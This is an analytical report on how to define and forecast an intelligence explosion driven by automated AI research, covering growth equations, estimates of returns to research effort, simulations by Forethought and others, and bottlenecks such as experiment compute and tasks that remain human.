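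In 2025 the policy referred to a dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling", and version 3.0, of February 2026, to two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Some readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The two measures differ greatly in practice. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

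*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) defines an explosion mathematically, without setting a threshold speed. In its model, growth is explosive if the rate at which algorithms improve rises without limit while every other input stays the same. Algorithms that improved slowly at first could therefore qualify, but a thousandfold improvement every year forever would not, because the rate would be constant.

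Such growth would explosively increase the number of AI systems a company could run. The intelligence of those systems would grow explosively only if it kept rising without limit as effective training compute grew, which Whitfill and Wu treat as an extra assumption.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a related term, self-sustaining acceleration, to mean that AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven explosion. It is not sufficient, because the acceleration could still be too slow to compress years of progress into months.

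### Four shapes of growth

People use "explosion" for at least four shapes of growth. The table shows how much effective compute might grow per year in each case, starting from tenfold a year.

| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| Faster but steady rate | 10-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Rate that keeps rising | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
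| Growth that would become infinite | 10-fold | 100-fold | Infinite after about seven months |

After a one-off jump, every later advance arrives a year earlier, but the rate of progress returns to normal. With a faster steady rate, the lead over the old trend grows by a year every year. With a rising rate, the line on a logarithmic graph bends upwards, although effective compute is still finite at every date.

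In the last row, each tenfold step takes about 62 percent as long as the one before. As with Solomonoff's doublings, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time, because 12 months, 7.4 months, 4.6 months and so on add up to about 31 months. Mathematicians call this pattern hyperbolic growth.

Hyperbolic growth can only describe part of an explosion, because physical limits prevent progress from becoming infinite. Chan and colleagues add that researchers must solve some problems one after another, which also limits growth. In their worked example, the pace reaches ten times today's after about 17 months, a figure a forecaster can take seriously even though the same arithmetic would make progress infinite about two months later.

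All four rows are the same for the first two years, and real data are much noisier than this table. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a dispute of this kind about Anthropic's test scores. METR concluded that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that part of the improvement in one model, Mythos, was a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Without that jump, the rate would be only about 1.4 times the old one.

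More data would help distinguish between the shapes. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of its measures and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. But even a good fit is weak evidence of how long a trend will last.

METR's definition does not depend on the shape of the growth curve. Effective compute would grow 100-fold in two years at the old rate, so a single jump worth a further 10,000-fold would meet the threshold even if progress then returned to normal. Whitfill and Wu's definition requires a growth rate that rises without limit, as in hyperbolic growth. Anthropic's threshold is a fixed multiple of the old rate, but the company must also expect further acceleration, so a one-off jump would not normally qualify.

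### Four test cases

The definitions give different answers in the following cases. The second case assumes that AI caused the speed-up, and the last assumes that AI caused a gain large enough to count as an explosion if everyone had shared in it.

| Event | METR | Chan and colleagues | Anthropic | Whitfill and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending boom with no help from AI | Only if enormous | No | No | No |
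| Threefold speed-up for six months | No | Unclear | Borderline | No |
| Jump in mathematics and coding alone | Depends on its economic value | Unclear | Depends on the capability measure | No |
| Gain that stays inside one company | Yes, if unreleased models count | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rate keeps rising without limit |

A spending boom could in principle count as an explosion under METR's wording, which sets no condition on the cause. But if efficiency kept improving 2.5-fold a year, training compute would have to grow 400-fold a year to qualify, or 160,000-fold in two years, and no plausible budget would pay for that. A boom that raised compute growth from fourfold to sixteenfold a year would bring combined growth from compute and efficiency to 40-fold a year, only about 1.6 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

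A real speed-up will probably have several causes. Anthropic requires only that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of it, which is much easier to show than that automation actually caused it.

Six months of progress at three times the old rate would not meet the definition, which requires six years' worth of progress, or a millionfold gain, over METR's two-year period. Those six months would bring 18 months' worth of progress. If the other 18 months were normal, the total would be three years' worth, or a thousandfold gain. To qualify, the six-month burst would have to run at nine times the old rate.

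Over a single year, however, six fast months and six normal ones add up to exactly two years' progress, which is Anthropic's doubling. Whether the event crosses the threshold could then depend on when Anthropic makes the assessment, because further acceleration might seem likely in the fifth month but not after the pace had fallen back. Chan and colleagues set no minimum duration, and a year and a half of progress in six months is a borderline case of "years" in "months".

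AI progress might speed up only in mathematics and coding. METR's panel would weigh models by their economic value, so much better coding could count for a great deal even if the models had not improved at managing projects or running laboratory experiments. Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, but an index composed mostly of mathematics and coding benchmarks would make a narrow jump look general.

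Some evidence of a speed-up covers only certain kinds of task. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled applies to "well specified tasks". Chan and colleagues expect that AI systems could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, but they do not specify how broad an explosion has to be. For Whitfill and Wu, better coding would matter only through its effect on algorithms. A single jump would not count as an explosion, though it could start research that kept accelerating.

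Whitfill and Wu model research at an individual firm, so they would count an explosion confined to one company. Chan and colleagues also don't require the systems to be public, and they warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. METR's published question doesn't name a developer or require a release, so a forecaster would need to know whether secret models count.

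Unreleased models can change the apparent shape of progress. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at Anthropic could look like a single jump at Mythos if only its public models are counted, but not if its internal models are included.

A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, without advancing the frontier. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past, and that METR gives catching up as one possible reason. One company's pace of progress may therefore double while the field's rises much less.

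Even experts who apply the same policy to the same company can disagree. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its own threshold, based partly on models it had not finished.

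Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What to ask before giving a probability

A forecaster should first specify whether progress has to be faster than in earlier years, and which ones, or faster than it would have been without AI. The forecaster should also specify which models and tasks count, whether AI has to be the cause, and who will judge the result.

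The dates can affect the probability as much as the size of the speed-up. METR's last possible two-year period begins in January 2027, so a threefold acceleration that started in mid-2028 would be too late to count. Someone who is almost certain of an explosion in the 2030s could therefore give METR's question a very low probability without contradicting themselves.

Some forecasts are also conditional. METR asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration, and then for the same probability assuming that AI had reached various levels of research ability. The conditional probability can be high even if the forecaster doubts that AI will reach those levels in time. The overall forecast is the conditional probability multiplied by the probability that the assumption is true, plus the probability that the acceleration happens without the assumption being true.

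## When AI that does AI research would keep speeding up

Automating AI research would speed it up at least once, when a large AI workforce takes over from a small human one. Whether progress would then keep getting faster is a separate question. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. AI systems can do every task in AI research.
2. Better software increases research effort, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
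3. More research effort makes software improve faster.
4. Research effort grows quickly enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.
5. Conclusion: software progress keeps speeding up, even if nobody adds any chips.

Believers and sceptics agree that ideas get harder to find, but not about how quickly.

### The condition for acceleration

Most of the quantitative work adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

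growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some newcomers repeat what others are doing or have to wait for their results. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time software efficiency doubles, the same researchers slow to 2^(−0.4), or about 76 percent, of their previous pace.

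With a fixed human workforce, R stays the same while S rises, so progress always slows. Companies have kept up the pace by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

After full automation, R depends on S. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = k × S for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of S = θ × k^λ × S^(λ − β)

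The growth rate now rises with S if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

The assumption that R is proportional to S is easiest to defend when better software lowers the cost of running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues note that even today's efficiency gains would enlarge a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The assumption is harder to defend when software makes AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous, because nobody knows how many extra researchers a gain in ability is worth. It could be worth far more than the equation allows, since many mediocre researchers may never produce what one brilliant researcher does.

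The equation also implies that each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it. The table compares two cases that differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 14 months |
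| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 23 months | 81 months |
| Long run | Infinite after about 31 months | Ever slower, but never stops |

In the first case, the doubling times of 4, 3.5, 3.0, 2.6 months and so on add up to about 31 months. As with any hyperbolic curve, some limit must stop the growth before then.

A value of r above 1 does not guarantee an explosion. If λ is 0.6 and r is 1.05, software efficiency must double 35 times before the pace of progress doubles. That is an improvement of more than 30 billion-fold, and software may well reach its limits first.

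A value of r below 1 does not rule out a very fast few years either. Suppose r is 0.75, as in the right-hand column, and full automation multiplies research effort by 100. With λ at 0.6, the pace of software progress immediately rises about 16-fold, then declines to its original level over about 20 doublings of software efficiency. If efficiency doubled every six months before automation, 20 doublings that would have taken ten years now take just over three, and more than six years' worth of progress arrives in the first year. This example leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, but it shows why the size of the initial jump can matter as much as r.

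### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past data. When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the effects of λ and β must cancel out, so λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of S). This means r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

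Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, compared these two growth rates. For language models, they used the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency described earlier, which is a doubling about every eight months and leaves out post-training. They also used an estimate that the amount of text a dollar buys doubled every 3.6 months, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for the efficiency of both training and running models, so r is above 1 if research effort took longer than six months to double. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort.

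The rate of improvement varies widely between fields. Efficiency took about 16 months to double in image recognition, but Eth and Davidson cite four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. In a broader study of algorithms, close to half of the types examined had barely improved in several decades. Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to language models because automated researchers will probably be language models too. If automated researchers are a different kind of AI, the estimate may not apply to them.

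Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in three subfields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each subfield and took the efficiency gains from earlier studies. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 percent credible interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

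Paper counts are a crude measure of effort, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at the inputs of a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. The equation uses continuous growth rates, which are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 respectively. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which gives a combined input growth rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing the efficiency growth rate of 1.1 by this gives an r of about 0.96, very close to the threshold.

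These estimates come from years in which researchers had more and more compute. In a software-driven explosion, the AI workforce would grow but the supply of chips would not. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction multiplies r by labour's share of research spending, about one-third, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Whether the correction should be that large depends on how well researchers can make progress without running more experiments.

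| Estimate | Central value of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models, paper counts | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 | – |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models, corrected for fixed compute | About 0.6 | – |

In a later simulation, Forethought also corrected for fixed compute but arrived at a median r of 1.2. It had also adjusted for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, which raises r. The disagreement is therefore about two corrections, one that lowers r and one that raises it, and there is little data on either.

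If r is below 1, the two chip loops described earlier could still make progress accelerate. Forethought thinks the software loop would probably accelerate on its own, and that all three loops together would very likely do so eventually.

### How large the acceleration might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates the period after full automation, with the number of chips held constant. It defines full automation as the ability to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

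The simulation uses values from 2-fold to 32-fold for the initial speed-up in software progress, with a median of 8, based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall, the researchers gave answers from 2-fold to 20-fold, averaging about 5. Forethought attributes about half of recent progress to software, so it converted this average into a tenfold speed-up in software alone. The corresponding figure was 28-fold when the same researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, which suggests that such guesses depend heavily on how the question is worded.

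The simulation uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives progress about a 60 percent chance of accelerating after the initial jump. It assumes that software can improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching its limits. About four of these would make training as efficient as human learning. Forethought admits that the rest are largely guesswork.

A computer draws values for these quantities at random, many times over, and follows software efficiency from one doubling to the next. After each doubling it lowers r slightly, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits. The results are:

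| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

These percentages assume that full automation has already happened, so they are not forecasts of an explosion by any particular date. The threshold of "three years' worth" is also high, because it means three years of progress from chips and software combined. Since chips are fixed, software alone has to supply all of that progress, which would otherwise have taken it six years.

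The initial jump probably matters more than the feedback. If r starts at its median of 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits. With the limits ten orders of magnitude away, that is about five or six doublings, after which progress slows. Much of the 60 percent therefore depends on the guess that the initial jump is an eightfold speed-up. To get ten years of progress in one, r has to stay high and the limits have to be far away.

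The simulation also assumes that software efficiency has recently been doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. That is faster than any central estimate given earlier for leading models. Forethought calls the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast over a year and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

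Chan and colleagues based their worked example, mentioned earlier, on a simpler calculation with no initial jump and no limit to software improvement. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of the current rate. Nine doublings would take about 17 months and raise the pace slightly more than tenfold, provided that r stays at this level and nothing else holds research back.

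The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed at 1.4, the same tenfold rise would take about three years instead of 17 months. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between λ and β determines how soon. The estimate of 17 months is therefore less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate.

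### Is the loop strong enough today?

All of these estimates apply when AI systems do all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, examines whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the research. Like Chalmers, they doubt that an explosion must follow, because diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could weaken the feedback even after full automation.

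They express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They directly make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they raise the capabilities of AI systems, which then contribute more to research. A self-sustaining acceleration requires that

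direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on progress) > 1

Here "progress" means the absolute amount by which algorithms improve in a given time, not the percentage growth rate. Under full automation with R = k × S, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through capabilities is λ. Their sum is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which is the same condition as before. The longer version, unlike the shorter one, can also be applied to a company that has automated only part of its research.

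Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for progress to keep speeding up, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point had raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that AI systems can complete. Research productivity would therefore have to at least double each time task length doubles, but at 9 percent a point it rises only about 1.5-fold.

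They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own. They don't rule out that it soon could, because they find that the gain per point has been increasing. Both the data and the model are highly uncertain, and the 9 percent is a rough calculation.

This is consistent with an r above 1, because r describes research after full automation. While people still do some of the work, doubling S less than doubles total research effort. If effort grows as S^a, with a below 1, the condition for acceleration becomes a × λ > β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, progress would accelerate under full automation, but before then only if a exceeded two-thirds. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but they say newer systems are probably getting close and automation is advancing quickly.

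Cunningham and colleagues also question whether better AI means more research effort of every kind. AI systems might become excellent at narrow optimisation, such as raising a benchmark score, without getting much better at finding the other improvements that progress depends on. Or they might speed up AI research without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. The equation with a single S cannot represent either possibility.

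The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is considerably more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9 and 15 percent differ by a factor of less than two. The two calculations may not measure the loop's strength in the same way, but both place it below the threshold.

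Naam doubts that AI systems are close to doing all the research, and he thinks diminishing returns are too severe for the feedback to sustain itself even if they were. His main evidence on automation comes from OpenAI's internal records. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Their success rate was 80 percent on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas one leading model achieved the same rate on three-hour tasks in METR's tests. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but a full research project would require an AI system to complete a great many such tasks in a row.

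Supporters reply that the trend matters more than the present level. Chan and colleagues point out that the length of tasks models can complete on METR's tests has doubled about every three months since 2024. A tentative extrapolation suggests that models would complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. Naam responds that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. If the length of real research tasks stays flat while benchmark results improve, the extrapolation fails. However, seven months of results from one company is a short record.

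Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects research ability to rise abruptly. Models went from unreliable addition to major mathematical results in about three years, and he argues that AI research resembles mathematics because persistence can uncover many easy improvements that people have missed. If he is right, the loop's strength today is a poor guide to its strength next year. METR's later assessment of Anthropic also counts against Naam's view that the loop is far too weak. The assessment attributes most of a recent acceleration to AI, although it relies on data that outsiders cannot see.

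The same post describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who dispute the premise that research effort will grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. In the growth equation, this means β is above zero, which supporters of the argument already assume. A positive β makes an explosion less likely, but whether one happens depends on whether β is larger than λ. Rising costs also matter less once research is automated, because software improvements then enlarge the workforce without anyone paying for more staff.

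### When every round takes time

The growth equation treats the feedback as continuous, as if each improvement enlarged the AI workforce as soon as it was discovered. But a company has to build the improvement into a model before that model can help find the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues that the usual models go wrong by ignoring it. He accepts that AI could speed up its own development, but disputes that an r above 1 implies growth that heads towards infinity at a fixed date.

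Such growth requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, so the length of the rounds must approach zero. They must also shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite, as Solomonoff's did by halving each time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on also approach zero, but their total length grows without limit, so the infinite point never arrives.

The size of the improvement in each round has surprisingly little effect on whether capabilities would grow without limit in a finite time. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, small and even diminishing gains are sufficient, provided their total has no upper limit. If the rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum, no finite gain per round is sufficient, however quickly the gains grow.

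Suppose r = 1.5, each round doubles software efficiency, and no round can take less than a month. The first round takes four months, and each one after it takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the rounds reach the minimum after ten doublings, or about 23 months. From then on, software efficiency doubles every month, which is four times the initial pace, but the pace stops increasing. Efficiency therefore never becomes infinite, as it would at 31 months without the minimum.

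Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. Some feedback loops are very short, since an AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work. But these loops affect only a small part of what makes a system better at research, and he expects their gains to run out unless the model itself improves. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades.

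If each round improves capabilities by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to have several phases:

1. People do the research, and capabilities grow at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth continues at a high but steady percentage rate.
4. Capabilities approach a limit, and growth slows to a halt.

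If the percentage gain per round keeps getting larger, growth can continue to accelerate after the rounds stop getting shorter. For example, a system might improve by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would keep rising, but capabilities would still be finite at every date. This is therefore not hyperbolic growth, though many readers of the economic models would take it for that.

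People who use the growth equation can answer that they never expected infinite growth, and Ord agrees that probably none of them do. Forethought's simulation includes a limit on software progress, and its main conclusions held in a version that used part of the software gains to speed up training. Eth and Davidson had suggested that more efficient algorithms could make training runs shorter and shorter. Ord grants that this would help for a while but expects the gains to stop once runs reach some minimum length. His objection therefore weakens accounts of infinite growth, such as Whitfill and Wu's definition of an explosion, more than it weakens the claim that years of progress could arrive in months.

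An estimate of r covers only the range of software efficiency observed so far, but long-run behaviour depends on the whole curve, including parts no one has reached. Ord regards a measurement above 1 as evidence for continued acceleration and one below 1 as evidence against it, but neither as proof. He recommends that companies also report their generation times for the main training run and for post-training.

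Another difficulty is what S represents in the equation. If S measures efficiency, a rising S means a larger workforce, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion. Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI system good at tasks where no computer can check the answer. But AI researchers would presumably also work on intelligence whenever that looked more promising than efficiency, so a model of efficiency alone may understate what they could achieve.

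Ord thinks ruling out infinite growth does not make the process safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

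## What could hold the acceleration back

An r above 1 is not enough for acceleration if researchers run short of something other than ideas. AI research also needs chips for experiments, time to train models, data to train them on and, for now, people to do the work that AI systems do badly. Any of these can become a bottleneck, an input that AI labour cannot replace and that limits the speed of overall progress. Most evidence on bottlenecks is indirect, and the most direct estimate, which concerns experiment compute, gave two opposite results.

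### Chips for experiments

Suppose a company's research workforce grew a hundredfold overnight while its stock of chips stayed the same. The added researchers could design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them and learn more from small tests. Or they could spend most of their time waiting for chips, because ideas eventually have to be tested.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute without limit. If σ is below 1, each input needs the other, and the scarcer one eventually sets the pace. Whitfill and Wu build this into the growth equation by splitting research effort R into research compute K and labour L:

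R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ). L is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, which grows as software becomes more efficient. The table shows how much R rises if γ is one-half, K and L both start at 1, and only L grows.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
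|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold | 250,000-fold | None |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5-fold | 88-fold | 512-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

If σ is above 1, progress accelerates if r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts for less, and λ × (1 − γ) must be larger than β for progress to accelerate. This is why r is multiplied by labour's share of spending, the correction that put Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. If σ is below 1, R approaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must eventually slow. It could accelerate forever only if β were negative, so that each discovery made the next one easier. In that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

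A σ below 1 rules out an explosion only in the strict sense, in which the growth rate rises without limit. With λ at 0.6, a 512-fold increase in R would multiply the pace of progress by about 42, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A twofold increase would raise the pace by only about half. The size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether σ is slightly below 1 or close to zero.

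Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute and labor AI companies bought. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by σ percent. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

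The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become far cheaper relative to labour, and companies had bought so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. Companies behave this way when compute can replace labour. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

The alternative version counts experiments instead of calculations. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

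number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute of the frontier model

Here x is the gain from extrapolation. If experiments a thousandth the size of the frontier run are informative enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

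The same spending leads to different conclusions in the two versions because a calculation became cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something whose relative price is rising probably cannot do without it. The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. If they do, the huge increase in research compute over the decade paid for hardly any additional experiments, so it is weak evidence of how well labour can replace them.

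Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. If the baseline were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not change σ, but doing so lowered it from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the baseline, but the alternative uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline is also less stable than they suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the baseline σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices another way.

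Better extrapolation from small experiments could relax the limit even if the second version is right. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, but AI researchers might learn to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller runs. If experiments could be a tenth of the size, the same chips would support ten times as many. If x rose in proportion to software efficiency, the number of experiments would grow along with the number of researchers, and the shortage would disappear. Chan and colleagues note that scaling laws already allow extrapolation from very small models, and that more research might improve it. They also cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. A company that used such predictions to test fewer bad ideas would need less compute.

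But small experiments can mislead. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so a small test would have underestimated it. Better algorithms that reduce the compute each experiment needs do not automatically help either. Chan and colleagues point out that the same algorithms also make the frontier run more efficient, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. To help, the algorithms would have to reduce the compute that experiments need relative to the models they are meant to inform.

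### Work that AI cannot yet do

The argument for acceleration assumes that AI systems do every task in AI research. If humans still have to do some of the work, that work limits how much the research can speed up. For example, if AI systems can do 90 days of the work in a 100-day project, the project can go at most ten times as fast, because the other 10 days remain even if the AI systems finish their part instantly.

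*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, to scientific research. If AI makes a fraction f of the work m times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f/m)

If f is 0.9, making the automated tasks 10 times as fast makes the whole about 5 times as fast. Making them 100 times as fast raises that to 9.2, and 1,000 times as fast to 9.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, and further speeding up the automated tasks adds little.

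Moving people to the remaining tasks does not raise the limit. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on work that only they can do, and AI takes over the rest, they can spend all their time on that work and do ten times as much of it, which is the same tenfold limit. To go beyond it, a company would have to hire more people, find a way to need less human work, or automate part of that work. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity from the share of tasks that AI performs and from how productive AI is at them.

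The limit rises whenever AI takes over another task. If the human share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 100-fold. So the speed of automation may matter more than how much of the work is human at any given moment. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using an economic model with several research sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the model, economic growth also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

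In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Their model includes hardware and the wider economy, so it does not show that software alone would be enough. It also does not show that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include two of the model's four developers, call it indirect evidence and say there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

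### Two unpublished research questions

To find tasks that could hold the acceleration back, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents whole research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Most tests of AI research ability ask an agent to improve a number, such as the speed of a training program, and agents have beaten human experts at some of these. Choosing what to investigate and recognising that an approach has failed are much harder to score automatically.

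The researchers found two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The papers' authors had spent months on the questions and could judge the agent's work in detail. One question concerned the structure of the "personas", or characters, that language models adopt, and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data.

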